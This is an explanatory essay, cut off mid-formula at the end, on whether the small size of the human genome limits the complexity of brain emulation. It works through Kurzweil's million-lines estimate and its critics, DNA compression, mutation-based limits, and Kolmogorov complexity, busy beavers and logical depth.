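# Can the genome bound what it takes to simulate a brain?

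## Genomes, brains and the three things one might want to bound

The human genome is the DNA that a person inherits, a sequence of about 3.1 billion chemical letters. It guides the growth of a fertilised egg into a body with a brain. The brain is a network of something like a hundred billion nerve cells, or neurons, which pass signals to one another at a hundred trillion or more junctions, called synapses. The genome fits in under a gigabyte of computer storage, while a bare list of the brain's connections would fill hundreds or thousands of terabytes. Some writers infer from this gap that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring looks, and that reproducing its workings in software should be easier than one would guess from the wiring. Others think this inference leaves out most of what makes a brain hard to reproduce.

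### The arithmetic of the gap

DNA is a double strand of four kinds of unit, the bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A always sits opposite T, and C opposite G, so one strand fixes the other and geneticists count in base pairs. Choosing one letter out of four takes two bits, a bit being a single yes-or-no choice. In *The first gapless, reference-quality, fully annotated genome*, the sequence of one Southern Han Chinese individual comes to 3,099,707,698 base pairs, X and Y chromosomes included. So:

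3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits ≈ 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

The choice of genome hardly matters. The sequence in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, which has no Y chromosome, is about 11 megabytes shorter. Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little information.

If each of a brain's 10¹¹ neurons is given a 37-bit number, its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, can be written as a list showing, for each neuron, the numbers of all the neurons it sends signals to. The list takes up about 460 terabytes with 10¹⁴ synapses and about 4,600 with 10¹⁵, without recording how strong each connection is. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying brains into software, allows eight bytes per connection, half for the address and half for the connection's current state,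 and arrives at 8,000 terabytes for 10¹⁵ connections. That is about ten million times the size of the genome, and the 460-terabyte list is about 600,000 times its size.

These inputs are uncertain. The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, points to an average between 61 and 73 billion. Synapse counts are even less certain. Stiles and Jernigan (2010), in *The Basics of Brain Development*, give more than 60 trillion, and other estimates reach ten times that or more. These uncertainties are far too small to close the gap. Dropping from 100 billion neurons to 61 billion, for example, saves only one bit per address.

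Small nervous systems have no such gap. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 10⁸ base pairs. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a full table of which worm neuron connects to which needs at most 9 × 10⁴ bits, while the genome has room for 2 × 10⁸, about two thousand times as much. For the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, they estimate that the genome falls short by five to six orders of magnitude, and they call this mismatch a genomic bottleneck. The human genome therefore has to contain rules for making connections, because it has no room to list them. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

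### How a genome becomes a brain

Here, a gene means a stretch of DNA that holds the recipe for a protein. Humans have about 20,000 genes. In *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025) found that the three main catalogues agree on 19,268 and list 21,871 in total. A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene and builds the protein. Stiles and Jernigan stress that the gene itself is inert and that the proteins are the active molecules.

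Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genome, but a neuron differs from a liver cell because it expresses different genes. Regulatory DNA controls much of this expression. It codes for no protein, but proteins called transcription factors attach to it and turn genes up or down. Transcription factors are also made from genes, so expressing one gene can trigger the expression of a second, which can trigger a third. A change in regulatory DNA can give an existing protein a new function. For example, osteocrin is a protein of bone and muscle that primates also express in the brain, where it affects how neurons grow their branches (Zhou, Song and Ming, 2023, *Genetics of human brain development*).

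The developmental programme is the genetically guided sequence of cell division, migration, differentiation and wiring that builds a brain. Two weeks after conception, the human embryo is still only a flat oval, two layers of cells thick. Over the next week, some cells of the upper layer crawl towards a slit in the surface and pass through it to the underside. Those that travel along the midline pass a cluster of signalling cells called the primitive node. A molecule from the node switches on a gene in the passing cells, which then secrete a protein. The protein binds to receptors on the cells above, which then become neural progenitors, the cells from which the neurons of the brain and spinal cord descend. Migrating cells that set out early end up near the future head and later ones nearer the tail, and a further signal from the node gives the progenitors above them a matching regional identity.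 Each cell responds to the molecules that reach it, so the sequence doesn't require a map of the finished body.

The later steps follow much the same order in all mammals, according to Zhou and colleagues. The sheet of progenitors folds into a closed tube, which swells into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. Progenitors along the tube's inner wall divide and produce neurons. This process, called neurogenesis, begins about 42 days after conception in humans and is largely over by the middle of pregnancy. The young neurons migrate to their places and differentiate into particular types. In the cortex, the excitatory neurons, which stimulate the cells they connect to, climb outwards along the fibres of the progenitors. Each new batch passes the one before, so the cortex fills from the inside out. Most inhibitory neurons, which reduce activity, form outside the cortex and migrate in sideways.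 Each neuron then grows dendrites, short branches that receive signals, and an axon, a longer fibre that sends them. The tip of the axon follows chemical cues in the surrounding tissue, and a synapse can form where it meets a suitable partner.

Most human synapses form after birth. Their number peaks at about three months of age in the auditory cortex, at 8 to 12 months in the visual cortex, and at two to four years in the prefrontal cortex, according to *Cortical Malformations*. The brain grows about fivefold between infancy and adulthood while its number of neurons stays almost the same, according to *Physical biology of human brain development*; nearly all the added bulk is connections and the fatty insulation around axons. The infant brain also makes many more connections than it will keep. Competition among them, influenced by the child's experience, prunes the excess. Sources differ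 on whether pruning stops at sexual maturity or in young adulthood, but either way much of the wiring settles after the child has begun to see, hear and move about.

### What would count as emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom describe it, means scanning a particular brain in detail and using the scan to build and run a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Unlike a simulation, which reproduces only outward results, an emulation in their sense also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make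 one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

Brain mapping and simulation have got furthest with small animals. The largest complete map to date covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly (Google Research, *A connectomics milestone*, September 2026). In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which has about as many neurons as the whole fly brain and ten times as many synapses.

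Sandberg and Bostrom grade success at brain emulation in steps. The lowest steps are only data: an inventory of parts, a complete scan, and a database that joins the two. The next step is a model that produces some recognisable brain activity, such as deep sleep or a waking state. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of behaviour typical of its species and can learn whatever a normal member can learn, without reproducing any particular individual. An individual emulation resembles one particular brain more closely than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. For an animal, they suggest testing whether someone could recognise a familiar animal in the emulation. They also list filling a social role, having conscious experience and being the same person as the original, but mostly set these aside because they are hard to test.

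The distinction between species-generic and individual emulation matters a great deal for arguments from the genome. Identical twins start from practically the same DNA and end up with different memories, so a genome alone could not yield an individual emulation. The genome might instead limit the innate design, the features of a brain that its species' genome reliably produces. A species-generic emulation needs that design plus the ability to learn. Anyone who says that simulating a brain will be easy ought to say which kind of emulation they mean.

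### Instructions, memory and operations

Even then, "how hard is it?" could mean how long the instructions are, how much memory the finished thing takes up, or how many operations a computer must carry out, and the answers can differ greatly.

A program that fills a one-terabyte disk with zeros might be fifty bytes long. The full disk holds 10¹² bytes, twenty billion times as much, and filling it takes roughly one simple step per byte. Suppose the program instead writes out the prime numbers in order, testing each candidate by dividing it by every smaller number, starting from 2, until one goes in exactly. The program is only a line or two longer and the full disk is the same size, but the work has gone from about 10¹² steps to something like 10²³ divisions. A better way of finding primes would cut that total enormously without making the program much longer. So we can't infer the amount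 of work from the length of the program or the size of the disk.

For a brain, the instructions include the genome, though it is disputed whether they include anything else. The memory is whatever a computer must hold to represent the finished network, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate at 8,000 terabytes. They estimate processing separately. A scan would need far more storage than the network it records. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

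Operations also need to be split into a rate and a total. Simulating an existing brain takes a certain number of operations every second for as long as the simulation runs. Growing a brain from its genome, by simulating its development from egg to adult (ontogeny), takes a total number of operations, performed once per brain. The usual unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, with FLOP/s for the rate. A machine can have plenty of one resource and too little of another. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single top-end graphics processor in 2025 could do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain fast enough, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the chip has 288 gigabytes.

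### The two inferences

The argument from the small genome starts from the fact that the genome is short and guides the building of the brain. The brain's innate design therefore contains no more information than the genome does, so it must be fairly simple and highly repetitive, however tangled the brain looks under a microscope. Engineers then need only find this compact design, rather than work through the brain connection by connection. Once they have it, simulating a brain should take less effort and computing power than the number of synapses suggests. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known argument of this kind.

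The inference from likeness rests on comparisons between species and does not need the genome to be small. It could hold even if the design that all mammals shared were hugely intricate. Mammalian brains have the same main parts and grow by the same steps. Their proportions are also similar. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the human cerebral cortex has about 19 per cent of the brain's neurons, compared with between 12 and 25 per cent in most mammals. A human brain then looks like a mouse's or a monkey's with more of everything. On this view, a working emulation of a small mammal's brain would already contain nearly all of the design, and emulating a human brain would mostly take more neurons and a bigger computer.

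## The argument from the size of the genome

Kurzweil set out his arithmetic in August 2010, in a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported it for Wired. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The design of the brain is in the genome.
2. At two bits for each of its three billion base pairs, the genome comes to about 800 million bytes.
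3. Removing redundancy and applying lossless compression (shortening a file in a way that a computer can exactly reverse) brings this down to about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that is for the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
5. That is equivalent to about a million lines of code.
6. So a million lines of code may be enough to simulate a human brain.

Terry Sejnowski, head of the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed with the estimate of a million lines. Kurzweil added that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone gave it knowledge and trained it. The million lines therefore have to cover the brain's innate design, including its ability to learn, but not what a person learns.

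### A limit on complexity, not a recipe

The date in the headline was wrong, since Kurzweil had said two decades, not one. Another version of the story, Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), gives the date as 2030, "just two decades away". *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post about the row that followed, reports that Kurzweil had also given 2030 before. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, an earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, he had predicted cheap enough hardware by 2020 and the software by around 2030. Perhaps someone confused the two dates.

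The report also let readers think that Kurzweil wanted to work out the brain from its DNA. The biologist PZ Myers read him that way in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, and objected that he would have "to simulate all of development from his codebase". Kurzweil answered in an open letter, which Myers quotes at length in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*. He said he had brought up the genome only to answer people who think a system comparable to the brain would take trillions of lines of code. He expected researchers to find the design by studying brains region by region. They can use the size of the genome only to limit how complicated that design can be, much as they could use the size of a program's file to limit how much there is to understand in it without opening it.

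Myers also rejected the limit. He thinks the first step is false, because interactions between cells, and between cells and their surroundings, add information as the brain grows. His objection is about what the genome's information can be said to produce, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic. We can check the other numbers by assuming Kurzweil is right about where the design comes from.

### Does the genome compress to 50 million bytes?

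The starting figure of 800 million bytes is fine. The compression step is wrong by more than a factor of ten.

Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026), in *Hecate*, tested a new DNA compressor against established ones on a complete human genome. The best result was 1.56 bits per letter, or roughly 600 million bytes in total, compared with two bits per letter for uncompressed DNA. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, compressed a human genome to 561 million bytes with a slower program that uses a neural network to combine the predictions of many simpler models. Good compressors therefore remove about a quarter of the file, while Kurzweil's argument depends on removing 94 per cent.

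Kurzweil expected the genome to compress so much because it is full of repeats. In a lecture, he gave the example of Alu, a sequence he said occurs 300,000 times (Kurzweil, 2007). Current counts are around a million, but each copy is only about 300 letters long, and together they make up about a tenth of the genome. Even if they took no space to store, the file would shrink by only about a tenth.

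They do cost something, because the copies have been mutating separately for millions of years and no longer match. Szewczyk and Rahmann give a formula for the cost of storing one sequence when the computer already has a similar one. If a fraction p of the letters differ, each letter takes about

h(p) + p log₂ 3 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The first term is the number of bits needed to record which letters changed, and the second is the number needed to record what they changed to. When one letter in ten has changed, the total is 0.63 bits per letter, nearly a third of the 2 bits needed to record each letter in full.

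This was already public when Kurzweil made his estimate. Matsumoto, Sadakane and Imai (2000), in *Biological Sequence Compression Algorithms*, reported that standard programs such as gzip made DNA larger. Specialised programs got below two bits per letter, and their own did only a little better. The confusion may have arisen because DNA is often stored as ordinary text, at eight bits per letter. Going from eight bits to 1.6 cuts the size by 80 per cent, but nearly all of that saving comes from dropping bits that DNA never needed. Anyone who applied such a percentage to the 800 million bytes would be counting the same saving twice. That Kurzweil or his sources did so is only a guess.

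Silva and colleagues mention that a human genome can fit into a much smaller file, of 4 million bytes, if the recipient already has another human genome to compare it with. Any two people's genomes are so alike that the file need only list the differences. The smaller file doesn't help the argument, because the other genome is then part of the instructions and has to be counted too.

### Counting only the letters that matter

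Lossless compression is the wrong test because it preserves every letter of the genome, including those that do nothing. A limit on the brain's design only needs to count the letters that make a difference.

One way to find these is to look for stretches of DNA that have changed unusually slowly during evolution, which suggests that natural selection has been removing mutations there. Geneticists who compare the human genome with those of other mammals mostly put the share under selection at 8 to 11 per cent. That is 250 to 340 million letters, or 62 to 85 million bytes at two bits per letter.

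Some of these letters carry less than two bits. A gene specifies each amino acid, the building block of a protein, with three letters, which could hold six bits. But there are only 20 amino acids and a stop signal to choose from, so the choice takes at most 4.4 bits. If the average letter under selection carries 1 to 1.5 bits, which is a rough guess, the total falls to between 31 and 64 million bytes. The total could also be higher, because a comparison between species can miss DNA that became useful only recently in human ancestry, and DNA whose length matters but whose letters don't. Broader definitions of function count any DNA that shows biochemical activity in some cell, which is as much as 80 per cent of the genome, but a protein can stick to a stretch of DNA without helping or harming the organism.

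Fifty million bytes is a reasonable estimate of the functional information in the genome, though it is unrealistic as a compressed file size. The estimate should not be reduced by further compression, because the functional parts of the genome compress least. Szewczyk and Rahmann cite a 1999 paper titled "Protein is incompressible". Myers mocked Kurzweil's figures by calculating that they left 12 bytes for RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, but he applied the sixteenfold compression evenly to everything. RHEB needs about 100 bytes, so the savings have to come from other parts of the genome.

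Kurzweil also reached a similar total without compressing the whole genome. He multiplied 26,000 genes by 3,000 useful letters each, which gives about 20 million bytes, and reduced this to 12 million. He then added another 12 million for regulatory DNA. The total of 24 million is close to the 23 million bytes of "useful information" in his reply to Lanier, though by 2007 his estimate was 50 to 100 million. The estimated number of genes is now nearer 20,000. His allowance for regulatory DNA is much too small. Less than 2 per cent of the genome codes for protein, so if 8 to 11 per cent is under selection, there is at least three times as much important DNA outside the coding stretches as inside them.

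A sceptic who rejects all of these estimates can count every letter of the genome without compression. The limit is then 775 million bytes, still about ten million times less than a finished brain takes up. Kurzweil needs the compression only for his figure of a million lines of code, not for his general point.

### Half for the brain, and 25 bytes to a line

Ganapati reports no reason for giving the brain half of the genome, and genes don't divide neatly between the brain and the rest of the body. RHEB stands for Ras Homolog Enriched in Brain, but the gene helps cells in many tissues match their growth to the nutrients available. FABP7, another of Myers's examples, is more specific to the brain, where certain progenitor cells make it during development. But they do so in response to Notch receptors, which tissues all over the body use. A program for building a brain would need all of RHEB,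 even though a program for building a liver needs it too. The safe limit for the brain is therefore everything functional in the genome, which is twice what Kurzweil allowed.

The genome could also overstate the information an emulation needs. A good deal of it supports tasks that a simulated neuron doesn't have to perform, such as burning sugar, repairing DNA and building a membrane. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the genome an emulation could leave out.

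The last conversion, from 25 million bytes to a million lines, allows 25 bytes per line. That is about the length of a short line of code, but ordinary code is repetitive, and a compressor can usually shrink it several times over. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are supposed to be compressed already. If code shrinks fourfold, 50 million bytes of compressed information would fill about eight million lines. That is well below the roughly 40 million in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and far below trillions. It would also be code for growing a brain rather than for running one, so somebody would still have to run the growth or find a shortcut.

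### A limit from mutation

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) reached a figure of 25 million bytes without relying on compression. His figure covers the whole organism, so it corresponds to Kurzweil's 50 million, and its match with Kurzweil's 25 million is a coincidence.

Yudkowsky started from the fact that copying DNA introduces errors. In mammals, the rate is about one error per hundred million letters per generation. Most errors in DNA that matters are harmful, and selection has to remove them as fast as they arrive or the genome will decay. He argued that removing each one takes about one death (or one failure to breed), however mild the error is. Biologists call this principle "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every embryo that carries it disappears at once, while one that kills one carrier in ten thousand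 will spread to about ten thousand people before it causes a death.

Selection can afford only so many deaths. If two parents have 16 children and two survive to breed, selection has picked one possibility in eight, which is three bits. For mammals, Yudkowsky assumed about one bit, meaning that half the offspring are lost. There is then one death per survivor, enough to remove about one new harmful mutation per genome in each generation. If L is the number of letters that matter:

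L × 10⁻⁸ ≤ 1, so L ≤ 10⁸ letters = 2 × 10⁸ bits = 25 million bytes

On this reasoning, nearly all of the other 2.9 billion letters have to be junk.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that this mixed up two meanings of information. If a programmer chooses only K bits of a program and the rest arise at random or by copying earlier bits, the design contains K bits in one sense, but someone reading the finished program might find that far more than K bits do something. Yudkowsky accepted that evolution can produce useful DNA faster than one bit at a time, for example by duplicating a gene and then altering the copy. But he replied that every useful letter is still exposed to copying errors, however it arose, so the limit on the total still holds. That seems a fair answer to Aaronson, but the limit has a different flaw.

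Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the result, but the two did not match. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the error rate. A later summary on the discussion site LessWrong explains why. One death can remove many mutations, because the individuals who carry the most are the most likely to die. Suppose people carry N harmful mutations on average. With random mating, the number varies from person to person by about √N, so if the half with the most mutations fails to breed, the average drops by roughly √N. The average holds steady when that drop equals the number of new mutations.

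If all three billion letters of the genome mattered, each copy would pick up about 30 new harmful mutations per generation. Removing each mutation by a separate death would take 30 deaths for each survivor. If the worse half of the population is lost each generation instead, the population settles at about 900 mutations each, since √900 is 30. With an error rate of 10⁻⁸, the inverse-square rule allows roughly 10¹⁶ useful letters, millions of times more than the genome has, so it does not limit the genome.

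Real selection isn't that efficient. Many animals with good genes drown or get eaten, and a whole generation is never ranked and cut neatly in half. The true limit presumably lies between the two calculations, but we can't locate it without knowing how selection works in actual populations. Comparisons between mammals suggest that Yudkowsky's version is too strict, since they show 250 to 340 million letters under selection and his calculation allows only 100 million. Yudkowsky later added a note advising people not to cite the calculation. He kept to the older and vaguer idea, which he credits to the biologist George Williams, that mutation sets some ceiling and that mammals reached theirs long ago.

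The one-bit assumption came from a 1995 paper by Robert Worden. A postscript in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates the 1995 paper's main result, that selection pressure on a part of an organism limits how fast the genetic information expressed in that part can grow. *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) derives another limit on the rate from the physics of error repair, and adds that learning lets organisms get around it. To get a total in bytes from a limit on the rate, one also needs to know how long the information has been building up and how much has been lost.

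### Repeated modules

In the open letter, Kurzweil also argued from the structure of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps with skills such as catching a ball. It contains a module of four types of neuron, which he said is repeated about ten billion times. The cortex has a more complicated module, repeated about a billion times. Such a design can be short because the number ten billion takes only 34 bits to write down. In the 2007 lecture, he estimated that the design of the whole cerebellum takes tens of thousands of bytes, which cover the four types of neuron, their arrangement, an instruction to repeat it, and some random variation each time.

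The figure of ten billion modules can't be right, because each would need its own Purkinje cell, and humans have some tens of millions of those at most. Purkinje cells are the large neurons that carry signals out of the cerebellum's cortex. Correcting the number weakens the argument only slightly, since a circuit repeated 15 million times is still very repetitive.

Myers agrees about the repetition but disputes what follows from it. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, share a recognisable shape, but each one is "as unique as a snowflake". He says these differences matter and the genome doesn't specify them. A brain made of identical pyramidal neurons wouldn't work even as a generic human brain, let alone as an emulation of Ray Kurzweil.

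This seems decisive for an individual emulation, because whatever makes one person's memories different from another's has to be somewhere in those differences, and knowing the standard module won't reveal them. It is much weaker for a species-generic emulation. If the genome doesn't specify the differences, then every healthy person has a different set, and every set works. A builder would need neurons that vary in the right ways and by the right amounts, but not any particular person's neurons. Kurzweil's description of the cerebellum already includes random variation within constraints. Somebody still has to find out what the constraints are, and the tissue's uniform look doesn't show how many there might be.

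### From a small design to an understood brain

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI might work like a brain, all think we can learn something important about the brain from the genome's small size, but they draw rather different conclusions.

Kurzweil's version of the argument is the most optimistic. He calls 50 to 100 million bytes "a level of complexity that we can manage" and expects researchers to manage it within a couple of decades. In the discussion under his post, Yudkowsky made the narrower claim that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit in 25 megabytes. He added that the brain's complexity starts to increase once it encounters the world, and he didn't say that anyone would find those algorithms soon. Only his calculation supports the 25-megabyte figure, but the same claim could be made with a larger number.

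Byrnes argues that the size of the genome limits how many specific innate features a brain can have. One of his examples is a brain connection that makes a malnourished animal use less energy to keep warm. Nothing in the chemistry of cells makes that connection likelier than countless useless ones, so some part of the genome must be responsible for it, and about 20,000 genes can produce only so many features of that kind. He thinks complicated growth doesn't remove this limit. A video game can generate a huge landscape from a short starting number, but finding a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to describe would require trying about 2¹⁰⁰ starting numbers.

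Byrnes bases his view that the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple less on genome size than on people's ability to learn rocket engineering, which resembles nothing in their evolutionary past. A learning method that copes with something so new can't rely on many special-purpose tricks. He expects people to work out the learning algorithm long before they understand every innate circuit, such as the one that contracts the right muscles for vomiting. A species-generic emulation would need the vomiting circuit too, so his optimism about brain-like AI doesn't extend to emulation.

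Byrnes's distinction exposes a weakness in Kurzweil's forecast, because a small genome limits how much there is to discover but not how long the discovery will take. A 256-bit encryption key fits on one line, yet nobody can find it by searching. The brain is surely easier than that, since researchers can open it up, record from it and interfere with it. But their progress depends on their instruments and ideas, which can't be estimated from the 25 million bytes.

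Kurzweil predicted that people would understand the brain's "basic principles of operation" within two decades, so by about 2030. Myers's complaint that he gave no way of measuring progress still applies. Ganapati quoted an estimate by the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha that simulating a human brain would take at least 36.8 petaflops (36.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) and 3.2 petabytes of memory. Supercomputers have long since passed both figures, but as of 2026 the largest brain that has been completely mapped is a fruit fly's. Kurzweil could point to good models of particular regions, as he did in 2007 with the cerebellum and the early stages of hearing and vision. But there is no agreed account of what the repeated module of the cortex computes, and the argument from repetition relied on that module most.

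## Why short instructions can require long computations

Kurzweil's limit is about the length of the instructions for a brain. An exact mathematical theory of such lengths can settle part of his dispute with Myers. It also shows that we can infer little about how long a program takes to run from its length.

### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object and then halts. The object must be in digital form, as a string x of 0s and 1s, and the program p must run on some fixed reference machine U:

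K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A string of a billion 1s has very low complexity, because a one-line loop can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, as Bédard (2025) explains in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has such a program.

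The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when the machine is also given y. The 4-million-byte file for a human genome can be decoded only with another human genome, so it puts an upper limit on the conditional complexity of the first genome given the second. Part of the dispute about Kurzweil's first step is over what to count as y, since only a living cell can read a genome.

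The choice of machine matters less than one might expect. Suppose a program q produces x on another machine, V. Then U can produce x too, by running an interpreter (a program that makes U behave like V) and giving it q. If the interpreter is b bits long:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + b

The constant b doesn't depend on x, and the same argument works in the other direction, so the lengths of the shortest programs for x on the two machines never differ by more than a fixed amount. This result, the invariance theorem, doesn't specify how large that amount is. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes a passage in which Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Either amount would be tiny compared with a genome of six billion bits. But if one machine is a laptop and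 the other is a fertilised egg, the interpreter has to simulate the egg, and Kolmogorov's guess no longer helps.

No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, find the first with K above a billion bits, and print it. That second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string it printed would have K below a billion bits, which is a contradiction. In practice people find upper limits. If a program prints the string, K is no greater than that program's length, but a shorter program may always turn up.

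### Short programs that run for a long time

The definition of K ignores time. A program counts as short whether it finishes in a second or outlasts the Sun.

The clearest examples are tiny Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simplified computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A machine with five internal states and two symbols needs ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule either halts the machine or gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, so there are 21 options per rule. That makes 21¹⁰ possible machines, about 17 trillion, so 44 bits are enough to specify any one of them.

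In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, runs for 47,176,870 steps and halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that no five-state machine runs longer from a blank tape and still halts. Mathematicians call the record holder for each number of states a busy beaver.

| States | Bits to pick out one machine | Most steps before halting |
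|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 21 |
| 4 | 33 | 107 |
| 5 | 44 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 56 | more than 2↑↑↑5 |

The last entry is a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. With twelve extra bits, the record run goes from one that a laptop can finish in about a second to one that no physical computer could finish.

Among programs of a given length that eventually halt, there is a longest running time, but no general formula can calculate it, or even an upper limit on it, from the length alone. With such a formula, someone could run any program up to the limit and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never stop. That would be a general method for telling which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that none exists.

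Busy beavers are extreme cases that mathematicians single out for their long running times, whereas real brains grow in a matter of years. But estimating how much computation that growth would take requires examining the process itself, because the size of the genome is compatible with almost any answer.

Kurzweil (2007) used a less extreme example himself when he compared the genome and the brain to the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that shows new detail at every magnification. He said its design was "six letters long". The formula is z → z² + c. To draw the set, a computer treats each pixel as a complex number c, which has two parts and so marks a point on a plane. It starts with z = 0 and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c. If z ever gets further than 2 from zero, it will grow without limit, and the pixel lies outside the set. If z is still within that distance after, for example, 1,000 rounds,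 the computer stops, treats the pixel as part of the set and colours it black.

A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels can take up to a billion rounds of roughly ten arithmetic operations each. Doubling the height and width quadruples the work without changing the formula. The six-letter formula omits the starting value, the test and the limit on rounds, but a complete program still needs only a few lines. Kurzweil wanted to show that a brain's design could be a billion times simpler than the finished brain, and the example does show that such a difference is possible. It also shows that a few lines of code can take up to roughly ten billion operations to run.

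### Logical depth and Levin complexity

A program can run for a long time even when a faster program would produce the same output. The five-state busy beaver champion leaves 4,098 ones on its tape, but a program that stored a copy of the finished tape could print it much sooner. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced the concept of logical depth to distinguish objects that need a long computation from those that don't.

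Roughly, an object's depth is the running time of its shortest programs. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, gives the exact definition: an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. Any faster program therefore contains at least s bits of padding. The allowance of s bits matters because the running time of the very shortest program is unstable. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, proved that for some strings, allowing one more bit reduces the running time from a quantity that grows faster than every computable function to an ordinary one.

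*Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) contrasts some simple cases. A record of coin tosses has high Kolmogorov complexity but is shallow, because the shortest program just prints it. A row of 1s is also shallow. A short program can compute the digits of π, but it takes a noticeable amount of time to run, so the digits are deeper than either.

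A brain could have both a short, slow program that grows it from an egg and a huge, fast one that reads out a scan. Whole brain emulation uses the scan, so it avoids the computation that growth would require but needs far more storage. Someone who wants to use the growth program needs to know how deep the brain is relative to the egg, meaning how long near-shortest programs take to compute the brain from the egg. There is little hope of proving this depth because, according to Bennett, proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort and proving that it is shallow is impossible in general.

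Bennett's slow growth law gives some reason to think that growth adds less depth than evolution did. It states that a fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability. Sterile broth won't quickly become a bacterial culture unless someone adds a bacterium, which already carries the results of a long history. A fertilised egg carries such results too. We still don't know how much computation growth requires, because a process that is short compared with evolution might take a computer a very long time to simulate.

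Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, combines length and time in one number:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t }, where p produces x in t steps.

*Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) motivates Kt by noting that a very short program isn't much use if it takes a million years to answer. Unlike K, Kt is computable. But Kt counts only the logarithm of the running time, so running a million times longer adds only 20 bits. If growing a brain in software took 10³⁰ steps, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the time would add about 100 bits to a genome of 6.2 billion. A low Kt therefore doesn't show that a brain takes little computation.

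### Does growth add information?

If a process involves no chance and no contact with the outside, the amount of information it starts with limits how complex it can become. The proof is short, and Aaronson uses it in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* when discussing how milk mixes into coffee. Myers was therefore wrong about such processes when he argued that measuring the initial information can't limit their complexity because the activities and interactions it sets off add progressively more.

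Call the starting state s₀, the rule that turns each state into the next F, and the state after t steps s_t. One program for s_t is "begin with s₀, apply F t times, and print the result". It has to contain the start, the rule, the number t and a few fixed instructions of length a, so:

K(s_t) ≤ K(s₀, F) + log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + a

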